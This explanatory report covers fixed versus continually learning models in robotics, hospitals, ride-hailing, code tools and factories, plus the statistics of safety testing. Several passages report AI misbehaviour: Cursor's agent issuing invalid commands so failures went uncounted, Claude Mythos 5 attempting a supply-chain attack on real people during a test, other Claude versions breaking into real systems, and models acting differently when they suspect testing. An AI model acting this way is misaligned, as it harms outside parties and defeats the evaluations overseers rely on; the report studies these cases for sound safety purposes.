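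Two more small networks then learn on the robot. A critic estimates how likely a movement is to lead to success, given the token and the joint positions. An actor edits the movement that the frozen model proposes. Training favours edits that the critic rates highly but penalises the actor for moving far from the proposal, so the robot tries small variations on a sensible movement instead of moving at random. The software sometimes hides the proposal to stop the actor from just copying it. Because both networks are small, the robot can update them hundreds of times a second.

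On the screw task, success rose from 20% to 65%. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives more detail on plugging in an Ethernet cable. The robot practised for 15 minutes of the two-hour training, and resets and other overhead took up the rest. The typical insertion fell from 228 time steps to 66, compared with 146 for a person steering the arm. Half of the robot's insertions were faster than any human demonstration.

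Catastrophic forgetting is hardly an issue here, because the large model doesn't change and the small networks control only the stage they were trained on. But each difficult stage needs its own practice, with a person there to judge whether each attempt succeeded. The method would suit a robot that plugs in the same cable all day better than one that is given a new chore every hour.

### How close this comes to continual learning

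The speed of updates is no longer the main obstacle. Learning While Deploying gets new weights to its robots in under a minute, and RL tokens can change a robot's behaviour after every attempt. Updating more often doesn't always improve performance, either. When Yu and colleagues sent out new weights every 100 training steps instead of every 500, the success rate for phone packing fell from 87% to 75%. With an interval of 1,500 steps, it was 80%.

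However, nobody has shown that such a loop can run for months. The live training sessions lasted hours, and the researchers then stopped training and measured a fixed policy. Wang and colleagues say that their update schedule may not suit long-term improvement and that their method doesn't explicitly model safety. A 38-second delay leaves no time to test an update in trial kitchens, so a company that checks each release before customers get it would have to run the loop much more slowly.

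It is also unclear how much fleet retraining helps a robot adapt to its own home. All the robots share one set of weights, which training adjusts to work well across the whole fleet. If 999 families keep their glasses on the right and one keeps them on the left, the recordings from that home have almost no influence on the weights. The robot there would still need a note in its memory about where the glasses go. Fleet retraining is better suited to things that are rare in any one home but come up often across thousands of homes, such as transparent cocktail shakers.

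Each robot could instead train its own copy of the policy, but the evidence on this approach is discouraging, though incomplete. When Yu and colleagues trained on human corrections from a single robot, success at assembling a stool fell from 63% to under 2%. They suggest that the policy had overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. But they measured success on other robots, and didn't test whether the policy might do very well in the surroundings it was trained in. RL tokens are a more promising way to adapt individual robots, because they leave the shared model unchanged and store what each robot learns in its own small network.

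The main results for all three fleet systems come from tasks that the robots had practised, though often with new objects or arrangements. They don't show whether practice at packing phones makes a robot better at packing lunches, or whether it damages skills that the robot didn't rehearse. Zhu and colleagues' results without replay suggest that such damage is possible, so it needs to be tested for before anyone calls the loop continual learning in the narrower sense.

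Commercial robots use a slower version of the loop. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two companies that run its models at customers' sites. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's pack orders in warehouses. When a robot gets stuck, remote staff step in, and the recordings help train the next version of the model. Adding Weave's recordings to the model's early training halved the number of times staff had to step in per load of laundry and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. One of Ultra's robots worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy.

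This is fleet retraining, but the robots run a fixed model until the next release. The versions that Weave and Ultra compared had learned their jobs by imitation rather than trial and error. The faster loops have so far run mainly under researchers' supervision. AGIBOT Finch's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), the company's own account of its system, opens with a kitchen assistant that must cope with a slightly higher counter and an unfamiliar shaker in its owner's house. The paper describes learning from robots in many homes and shops as something for the future.

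## Fixed models in automated decisions

Many fixed models are used outside robotics, to estimate which patients are becoming dangerously ill, which machines are about to fail, or which line of code a programmer will write next. The four sources of change that affect a household robot also affect these models. But some of them can learn much more easily than a robot can. A bad suggestion in a code editor breaks nothing, and the programmer reacts within seconds. A few companies with feedback this good already let their models learn throughout the day. Hospitals get slower and more ambiguous feedback, and they mostly rely on fixed models.

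### Changed inputs and changed meanings

A decision model predicts an outcome *y* from inputs *x*. The probability of meeting a particular case with a particular outcome is a product of two parts:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*)

The first part describes which cases turn up, and the second describes what happens in each kind of case. Statisticians call a change in the first part alone covariate shift, and a change in the second part concept drift. Covariate shift occurs if a hospital opens a ward for the elderly and admits more 85-year-olds, but a given blood pressure at that age carries the same risk as before. If the hospital switches to a laboratory test that gives higher readings, there is concept drift, because the same reading now comes from a healthier patient.

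Covariate shift and concept drift can both make a model less accurate, but the remedies differ. After covariate shift, the old records are still correct, so a developer can keep training on them and give more weight to patients who resemble the new ones. After concept drift, some of the old records are misleading, and the developer needs outcomes from after the change. Supply chains are subject to both. *Continual Test-Time learning in Supply Chain* (2026) describes how predictions become less reliable as demand, orders and disruptions change. A customer who starts placing larger orders changes the inputs, while a port strike can make a supplier's good delivery record a poor guide to its next delivery.

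Changes in the inputs are easier to monitor because nobody has to wait for outcomes. The factory control system in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) compares incoming sensor readings with the training data. One of its measures is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>) ln(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>/*q*<sub>*i*</sub>)

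Here *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of training readings in range *i*, and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of recent ones. If 10% of the training readings were above 80 degrees and 30% of recent ones are, the index is 0.27. Many practitioners treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift. But if a worn tool starts producing faulty parts at the same temperatures as before, the index stays at zero. No test that uses only inputs can detect a change in how they relate to outcomes. The factory system therefore has other triggers for retraining, which it checks weekly: worse performance, a change of equipment, or enough new data since the last update.

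Another approach is to monitor the model's errors. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) does this for a 3D-printing process. Its detector can catch either kind of change once accuracy falls, but it can't distinguish between them. In one run it raised an alarm although the researchers had added no new disturbance. The last update had improved the predictions, but most of its data came from lower nozzle positions. The nozzle rises as the part grows, so the process moved beyond the conditions the update covered.

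To monitor a model's errors, an operator needs the right answers, which may arrive late or never. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) examines models that predict failures in computer systems, where software updates, new hardware and changing workloads can all cause drift. It tests a drift detector that doesn't need those answers, but notes that earlier work most often just retrained the models periodically.

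### Sepsis alerts and drift in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies many American hospitals with record-keeping software, built a model that warns staff when a patient seems likely to develop it. Epic trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, which tested the model on patients whose data had not been used to build it.

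Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays from late 2018 and most of 2019. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert threshold they tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

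These results show that the model transferred poorly to Michigan, but not that it had become worse over time. Michigan's patients differed from those in the training data, the researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic, and several years had passed. To isolate drift, researchers would have to test the frozen model at one hospital in successive years, using the same definition of sepsis. Isolating poor transfer would require tests at several hospitals in the same year. Epic revised the model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. Local training helps with transfer, but the resulting model can still become less accurate over time.

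The COVID-19 pandemic caused a clear case of drift at the same hospital. Fever had been a sign of bacterial sepsis, but in the spring of 2020 it often meant COVID-19. The hospital's AI committee deactivated the model that April because it was producing spurious alerts. In another study, Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients who set off an alert at 24 American hospitals rose from 9% to 21% around that time. Some of those patients really were sicker, so the rise does not directly measure lost accuracy.

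Slower drift can make a model's risk estimates less accurate even if it still ranks patients correctly. In a study published in 2017, Sharon Davis and colleagues used 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals to train models that predicted kidney injury, then tested them on admissions from the following nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but increasingly overestimated their risk. A hospital can often correct this without retraining the model. For example, halving every patient's predicted odds lowers a risk of 20% to 11% and one of 50% to 33%, without changing the order of the patients.

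In a 2025 study in JAMA Network Open, Vallijah Subasri and colleagues studied general medicine wards in seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. They found significant shifts in the data linked to patients' demographics, the type of hospital and changes in laboratory tests. When the researchers updated their model after a monitor detected drift, its predictions during the pandemic improved. Adapting the model from one type of hospital to another gave mixed results, which is another reason to treat transfer and drift as different problems.

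The Epic model is also vulnerable to changes in when doctors order tests. In 2024, another Michigan team reported that the model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from patients' whole stay, 0.62 when they used only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they used only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from data that reflected what doctors already suspected. If doctors start ordering tests at different times, perhaps because of the model's alerts, the same inputs will no longer reflect the same suspicions.

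### When predictions change the outcomes

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for cases where a model's predictions influence the outcomes being predicted. Suppose 40% of a group of patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and a model correctly predicts 40%. Nurses respond to its alerts with antibiotics, and only 20% develop sepsis. The records then make the model seem to have overestimated the risk twofold, although its alerts led to treatment that prevented half the cases.

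Retraining on those records can make things worse. Let *θ* be the predicted risk and let *a* measure how strongly the staff respond to it, so that the share of patients who fall ill is 0.4 − *aθ*. If each new version predicts the rate that occurred under the last one, then

*θ*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = 0.4 − *aθ*<sub>*k*</sub>

With *a* = 0.5, the predictions go from 40% to 20%, 30%, then 25%, and eventually settle at about 26.7%. With *a* = 1, they alternate between 40% and 0% forever. The hospital treats everyone, sees no sepsis, concludes that nobody is at risk, and stops treating. Sepsis then returns to 40%, and the hospital treats everyone again.

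Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. Retraining converges if *ε* < *γ*/*β*, where *ε* measures how far the data move when the model's weights change by one unit, *γ* describes how sharply the training error curves upwards around its minimum, and *β* describes how smoothly the error varies. In the sepsis example, this condition reduces to *a* < 1.

Retraining can settle on a model that looks accurate but leaves patients worse off. In this example, the stable model predicts that 26.7% of patients will fall ill, and 26.7% do. The original model predicted 40% and looked badly wrong because its alerts kept the rate to 20%. The patients would have been better off if the hospital had never retrained it. To avoid this, the hospital needs to estimate what would have happened without the alert, for instance by recording who received treatment and accounting for its effect.

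A model's decisions can also determine which data exist. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan, so if a fixed model wrongly rejects a group of reliable borrowers, the bank will never get the repayment data that would reveal the mistake. Missing data also hid failures at Cursor while the company was training its coding agent on customers' sessions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company had discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then never counted against it. The company fixed this by keeping the invalid commands as negative examples.

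### Learning all day at Lyft

Lyft's ride-hailing service must decide which driver should pick up which passenger. The nearest driver isn't always the best choice, because each trip also determines where the driver will be available next. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company replaced its matching algorithm with one that learns continuously. Every few seconds, the software matches waiting passengers with available drivers, choosing the set of matches with the greatest total value.

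To judge a match, it needs the value *V*(*s*) of having a driver in situation *s*, meaning the amount an average driver at that place and time will go on to earn. After each match, it updates this estimate:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*(*r* + *γ*<sup>*d*</sup>*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*))

Here *r* is the fare, *s*′ is the destination, *d* is the length of the trip, *γ* discounts later earnings, and *α* sets how fast the estimate changes. Suppose a driver in Oakland at 7 am is estimated to be worth $225, and a $45 fare takes the driver to a part of San Francisco where a driver is worth $200. Ignoring the discount, the trip was worth $20 more than expected. With *α* = 0.1, the estimate for Oakland rises to $227. If a driver sits idle, the estimate falls slightly.

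Lyft's estimates rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve in Miami, when passengers outnumbered drivers, and came back down a few days later. Lyft stores them as a weighted sum of numbers for areas, times and types of vehicle. The engineers considered neural networks but thought them too opaque for such a critical part of the business.

Lyft couldn't test the algorithm in the usual way, by giving it to half its customers. If the algorithm spread drivers around a city more sensibly, the other half would benefit too, and the comparison would understate the effect. Lyft instead ran a switchback test, in which whole regions alternated between the old algorithm and the new one. In a simplified version, a computer randomly assigns one algorithm to Monday's first hour and the other to the second, then swaps them a week later. In practice, Lyft needed periods of more than four hours, because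 most measures took two or three hours to settle after each switch.

With the new algorithm, Lyft failed to find a driver for 13% fewer requests, and passengers cancelled 3% less often. The company estimated that the algorithm would add more than $30 million a year in revenue and introduced it everywhere in 2021. But the test compared it with an older algorithm that lacked these live estimates of drivers' future earnings. Part of the gain must come from planning ahead, which is also possible with a fixed model. Some earlier ride-hailing systems learned such estimates from past trips and left them unchanged for perhaps a week. A test against one of those systems would show how much the live updates add.

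### New versions every two hours at Cursor

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next action and suggests it. The programmer can press Tab to accept the suggestion or ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. They wanted it to make fewer suggestions that were likely to be wrong.

In a simplified version of their method, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability *p* of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

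0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A model that maximises its reward will therefore show a suggestion only if it estimates the chance of it being accepted at more than 25%. The training method needs examples from the current version of the model, so after each update the company has to release the new version to customers and collect new reactions. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours.

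The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and customers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Customers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and received fewer unwanted ones. The comparison shows that training on customers' reactions produced a better model. As at Lyft, it doesn't isolate the value of continuing to learn, because it doesn't show how quickly the new model would have fallen behind if Cursor had then frozen it.

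Both companies get feedback that is quick and nearly free. A fare or a press of the Tab key is already part of the service, so nobody has to be paid to judge the result. Each decision also has low stakes, since a poor match wastes a few minutes and a poor suggestion only a glance. With so many decisions a day, random errors in the feedback largely cancel out. Cursor's coding agent, which takes on longer jobs, now gets its feedback within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to come every few hours or less often as the jobs grow, although customers give clearer feedback on a finished piece of work than on a single edit. The improvements they measured for the agent were also smaller, with 2.28% more of its edits surviving in customers' code and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

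A hospital has none of these advantages, because it may take days to find out whether a patient had sepsis, treatment obscures the answer, and an error can be fatal. Predicting the failure of a well-maintained machine is difficult because failures are rare.

### Recovering old data at Bosch

Factories that do update their models face catastrophic forgetting, just as robots do. Experience replay would help, but it needs old data, which a manufacturer can't always keep because there is too much of it or company rules forbid it. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) tested a way around this at the engineering company Bosch. Their method, ReCL, reconstructs old training examples from the network's own weights.

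Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024) explain how it works in an earlier version of the paper. When certain kinds of network train for long enough, their weights approach a weighted sum of the network's gradients on individual training examples. The software starts with random examples *x*<sub>*i*</sub> and adjusts them, along with the coefficients *λ*<sub>*i*</sub>, to minimise

‖θ − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> ∇<sub>θ</sub>Φ(θ; *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)‖²

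where Φ is the network's output and θ its weights. If the sum comes close to the actual weights, the invented examples should resemble the real ones. The software then uses them for replay in place of stored data.

The researchers tested the method on standard image collections, a public industrial dataset, and two sets of Bosch data, one of them from high-volume precision machining, and report large gains in every experiment. The theory behind it doesn't cover networks with some common components, such as bias terms. Security researchers know this kind of reconstruction as an attack, because it can reveal private training data. An organisation such as a hospital or bank that deletes its old records but keeps the model may therefore still hold some of the information in them.

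### When to retrain

If a company can't update its model continuously, it has to decide how often to do so. A simple calculation gives a starting point. Suppose each retraining costs *C*, including the testing, and restores the model completely. After that, the daily loss from using an ageing model grows by *r* every day, so it is *rt* on day *t*. Over an interval of *T* days, the losses add up to about *rT*²/2. The average cost per day is then

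*C*/*T* + *rT*/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer, and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives −*C*/*T*² + *r*/2 = 0, so the best interval is

*T* = √(2*C*/*r*)

If retraining costs $20,000 and the daily loss grows by $100 a day, the company should retrain every 20 days. These figures are only an illustration, but they show that the exact interval matters less than one might expect:

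| Days between updates | Retraining cost per day | Average loss per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |
| 20 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 40 | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |

Waiting twice as long as the ideal, or half as long, raises the total cost by only a quarter. Because the ideal interval varies with the square root of the cost of retraining, updates have to become much cheaper before it pays to make them much more often. To shorten the interval from 20 days to two, the company would have to cut the cost of retraining from $20,000 to $200. Regulation can lengthen the interval, since the maker of a medical device may have to include the cost of getting an update approved.

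Retraining does not restore the model completely when outcomes are delayed. If the company learns the right answers 30 days late, a newly retrained model is already 30 days out of date. The average daily cost becomes *C*/*T* + *rT*/2 + 30*r*. The best interval is still 20 days, but the delay adds $3,000 a day, more than all the other costs combined, and no retraining schedule can reduce it. The company would gain more by getting the answers sooner than by changing the schedule.

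Sudden shifts are a problem for any fixed retraining schedule. Suppose a supplier goes bankrupt and the model's predictions start costing the company $5,000 a day. If the company updates the model every 20 days, the next update is on average 10 days away, and the company loses $50,000 in that time. It would do better to retrain when something changes.

*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026) simulates the choice of when to retrain a fixed model. Katz ran two copies of a simple statistical model. The deployed copy stayed frozen, while a shadow copy kept learning from new data but made no decisions. Katz calls the gap between them learning debt, and uses it to measure how much the frozen copy has missed. The gap grows with time even if the world stays the same, so Katz subtracted the growth normal for the model's age and retrained the deployed copy when the remainder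 passed a threshold.

Across 72 simulated conditions with a shift, Katz's threshold cost about a third less on average than a well-chosen fixed calendar, saving 39% for sudden shifts and 27% for gradual ones. When nothing changed, the calendar still retrained the model about 47 times in 200 periods, compared with 1.4 times for the threshold. But a standard method that accumulates evidence of worsening predictions came within 3% of Katz's on average, so most of the benefit seems to come from watching for change at all. The advantage over the calendar also shrank when retraining was very cheap. These results assume that the shadow copy learns reliably and that outcomes arrive promptly, which may not be true in a hospital.

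Katz also gives a simpler rule, which is to retrain when the expected loss from waiting one more period exceeds the cost of retraining. This works badly if the periods are short and the loss continues. In the example above, the daily loss doesn't reach $20,000 until day 200, ten times the best interval, and the average cost would be about $10,100 a day instead of $2,000. Katz acknowledges that the rule looks only one period ahead. The versions of his method that used this one-period comparison saved about 20% compared with retraining on a calendar schedule, less than the tuned threshold saved.

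Detecting a sudden shift immediately doesn't provide the data needed to train a new model. In April 2020, hospitals had only a few weeks of records from patients with COVID-19, and much of what the sepsis model had learned about fever from older records no longer applied. Michigan switched the model off, which didn't require more data.

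## What testing can establish about a fixed model

Freezing a model's weights prevents it from learning in use, but it also means that the weights testers examine are the ones people will use. If a household robot breaks no glasses in a trial kitchen in May, the same network will be handling glasses in customers' homes in June. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this the main benefit of freezing. When a government institute tests a model for dangerous capabilities, its findings are about the product that ships, and they stay about that product until the developer changes the weights. If the model learned in use, the findings would gradually come to describe a version that nobody has any more. Many current methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single static model, according to the abstract of a 2025 keynote talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*

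A test of the right model can still be too small or too easy, or take place in the wrong kitchen.

### Reproducing and tracing failures

Suppose a family reports that its robot let go of a glass in mid-air. If the robot stored its camera images, instructions and notes, along with the random numbers it used to pick its movements, engineers can run the same model weights on these records and get practically the same commands. They can then delete a note or brighten an image and check whether the model still commands the robot to let go.

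In July 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The targets were real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran the model again in simulated copies of the test. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

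A name such as GPT-4-0613 refers to one fixed version of a model, so investigators know which weights to examine. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes searches of stored transcripts for tests in which Claude had broken into real systems. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth, which Anthropic later traced to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Anthropic could also compare versions, and it reports that the biased reasoning behind the incidents has decreased across its production models over time. The developer of a model that learns in use could allow the same kind of investigation by saving a copy of the weights after every update, but there might be thousands of copies, and nobody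 would have tested most of them.

If a robot breaks more glasses after an update, the company can reinstall the old weights, which already have a track record. Customers can't change the weights. Someone who keeps giving a robot misleading corrections may fill its memory with bad notes, but the weights on other people's robots stay the same. Those corrections might end up in the training data for the next release, but testers can examine that release before customers get it.

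### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the robot puts away 300 glasses in testing and breaks none. If its true chance of breaking a glass is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, statisticians look for the *p* that makes such a clean run only 5% likely:

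(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a robot handles glasses in 300 trials without breaking any, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A robot that broke more than 1% of glasses would get through 300 trials without a breakage less than 5% of the time.

The 1% bound from 300 clean trials still allows a robot that handles 20 glasses a day to break 73 a year. To show with the same confidence that the robot breaks no more than one glass a year on average, testers would need about 21,900 clean trials. A single breakage in the original 300 would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

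Small tests provide very little information about how often a robot fails. A robot that completes 20 trials without failing could still have a failure rate of 14%. For a robot that succeeds about half the time, *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way after 10 trials and 10 points after 100. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, recommends about 100 physical trials for each reported success rate.

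For rare disasters, the numbers become enormous. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. If *R* is the probability of driving a mile without a failure, then *n* clean miles give a confidence of

*C* = 1 − *R*<sup>*n*</sup>

so the distance needed is

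*n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln *R*

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With *C* = 95%, the formula gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. The same formula gives much shorter distances for more common events:

| Event | US rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
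|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | about 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | about 4 weeks |

These distances are minimums, because even a very safe fleet will eventually have a fatal crash. One death during testing raises the distance needed to support the same claim to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate like the human one to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the hundred cars about 400 years.

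A company could reach 275 million miles sooner by using more than a hundred cars. In a mailing-list discussion of the RAND calculation, one participant proposed 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year. Together they would cover 625 million miles a year and reach 275 million in about five months. But a fleet that large would presumably be carrying customers, so the evidence would arrive only after release. The miles also count in full only if every car has the same weights throughout. Frequent releases help keep a model up to date, but they leave less direct evidence about each version. If the company issued new weights every month, each version would drive about 52 million miles. Even if nobody died, the bound for that version would be 5.8 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

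Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends the RAND calculation while granting that its assumptions are normally wrong. The calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, so it shows how much a driving record could prove under the best possible conditions. If the record doesn't support a company's claim even under those conditions, the company has overstated its evidence. Strigini and Bev Littlewood made a similar argument in 1993 about airliners, for which the goal was at most one accident per billion flying hours. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of flight without an accident, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

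But developers don't rely on mileage alone. As Strigini points out, they take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and how much confidence a clean record justifies depends heavily on how confident they already were. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) statistically combines evidence from these precautions with the driving record. It also suggests giving some jobs, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, to simple subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Similarly, a few lines of ordinary code could cap the speed of a household robot's arm. The cap would apply whatever the network's output was, so engineers wouldn't have to estimate by trial how often the arm exceeds it.

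### What carries over to new weights

The company's 300 clean trials tested the old network, which the robots will stop using once the company trains new weights. The new network may behave much like the old one, since most of its training data are probably the same. But because of catastrophic forgetting, training meant to improve towel folding can make the robot worse at gripping a glass.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a reliability claim only if they were run on the version of the software that the claim covers. For machine-learning components, it says that reusing results from earlier versions is probably infeasible, because engineers can't explain the models well enough to know what a change affects. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotics research, likewise says that new weights must be validated before release.

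Throwing out all the old evidence seems wasteful if there are good reasons to think the new version is at least as safe. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much of it an assessor can keep. In their example, a self-driving car has a record from winter, and the assessor wants to show that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 driving scenarios in summer. The assessor starts 80% confident, for each season, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. Many probability distributions fit those beliefs, so the method uses the lowest confidence that any of them would give.

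After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident in the claim. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%. About 120 more summer scenarios would have the same effect, so each winter scenario counts for roughly an eighth of a summer one. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving hardly helps, because it can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse.

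In this example, the car stays the same when the season changes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, and a retrained network is probably a harder case. The assessor can support the claim about summer with weather and traffic data, which in the example show the share of dangerous scenarios falling from 14% to 9%. For a retrained network, there are no comparable records to show that the new weights perform at least as well as the old ones in rare situations.

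Comparison tests can provide some of that evidence. Because both releases are frozen, testers can run them on the same arrangements of glasses and look at the cases where only one succeeds, since the other cases don't show which is better. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, it takes 57 matched pairs to detect a difference of 20 percentage points at the usual statistical standards. In one case the review describes, scoring how far the robot got, instead of only whether it succeeded, cut the number of trials from 80 to 18. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines such scores with a procedure that lets testers stop once they have enough evidence.

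Such tests are good at finding large differences, but small increases in rare failures are much harder to detect. If the old release broke 0.1% of glasses and the new one breaks 0.5%, the new release has a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without breaking a glass (0.995<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.22).

More of the old evidence still applies when only one part of the system changes. For example, after a robot uses RL tokens to practise inserting a screw, tests of the other stages should remain mostly valid, although the next stage may now start with the screwdriver in an unfamiliar position. Tests of the motors and of a speed limit written in ordinary code also remain useful if those parts haven't changed.

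A company can also gather evidence about new weights gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys cars in stages. Early stages limit the harm a bad release could do, and safe operation in each stage increases confidence in the next.

### How a valid test can mislead

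The 3/*n* bound assumes that the trials resemble use, that conditions hold still, and that everything else in the system stays the same along with the weights. The overall failure rate can be written as

*F* = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> P(*c*) *f*(*c*; θ, *h*)

P(*c*) is how often the robot encounters context *c*, and *f* is its chance of failing in that context, given its weights θ and its hardware *h*. Freezing the weights fixes only θ. P(*c*) and *h* can still change, and the robot that puts away glasses illustrates the problems this can cause.

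Suppose the robot's 300 trials without a breakage took place in ten trial kitchens, all with closed cupboards at shoulder height. In 5% of customers' homes, the glasses go on a high open shelf, where the robot breaks 40% of them. If it breaks none in the other homes and handles the same number of glasses in every home, its overall failure rate is 2%, twice the bound from the test. The bound was calculated correctly, but it applies only to the mix of kitchens in the test. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a robot's performance relative to a particular distribution of environments, from which testers have to draw their samples.

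The trials may not be independent, either. If success depends mainly on the kitchen, 30 trials in one kitchen tell the testers little more than one would. The sample size is then closer to 10 than to 300, and the testers can conclude only that the robot has trouble in no more than about 26% of kitchens. The same applies to claims about new objects, for which *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* counts objects rather than trials. Jobs can also affect one another. For example, a badly placed glass may cause no trouble until the robot tries to fit the next one beside it. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, starts each job in whatever state the last one left, and warns that treating the jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty.

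The remedy is to test in more kitchens, with fewer trials in each. Simulation can easily add variety, but only if it predicts what happens on the physical robot. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method that combines simulated and physical trials. It reduces the number of physical trials by up to a quarter when the simulated and physical results match closely, but saves none when they are unrelated.

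The robot was also new when it was tested. If wear on the gripper raises the breakage rate from 0.2% to 3% over ten months, the original figure will be far too low for this robot, although still correct for a new one. The owner could replace the gripper pads on a schedule, or the company could repeat the test with worn pads to find out when they become unsafe.

Other parts of the system can change while the weights stay the same. The company might add "work quickly" to the standing instructions, or install camera software that delivers each image a tenth of a second late. A repair shop might fit softer gripper pads. A tester can treat each change as a new version of the system and repeat the relevant trials.

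Memory is harder to deal with because it is meant to change after testing. If a family asks for its glasses to go on the top shelf, the robot may store a note that leads it to attempt a reach nobody tested. Ten thousand robots with identical weights will soon each have different notes. Testers can try a wide range of notes before release, and the company can limit what a note can change, for instance by letting it set the arm's destination but not its speed. Still, the more a fixed model relies on memory to adapt, the less its original test covers. Rolling back the weights doesn't roll back the notes, so the old network may read notes that a newer one wrote, a combination that may never have been tested.

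Anthropic's incidents show how much can depend on something outside the model. An evaluation partner had built the cybersecurity tests as simulations, and Claude's instructions described them that way, but a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not found misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured exercise that has no legitimate solution.

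### Models that suspect a test

A language model's context can contain clues that someone is testing it, such as an implausible company name or an unusually tempting chance to cheat. A model with fixed weights can therefore behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

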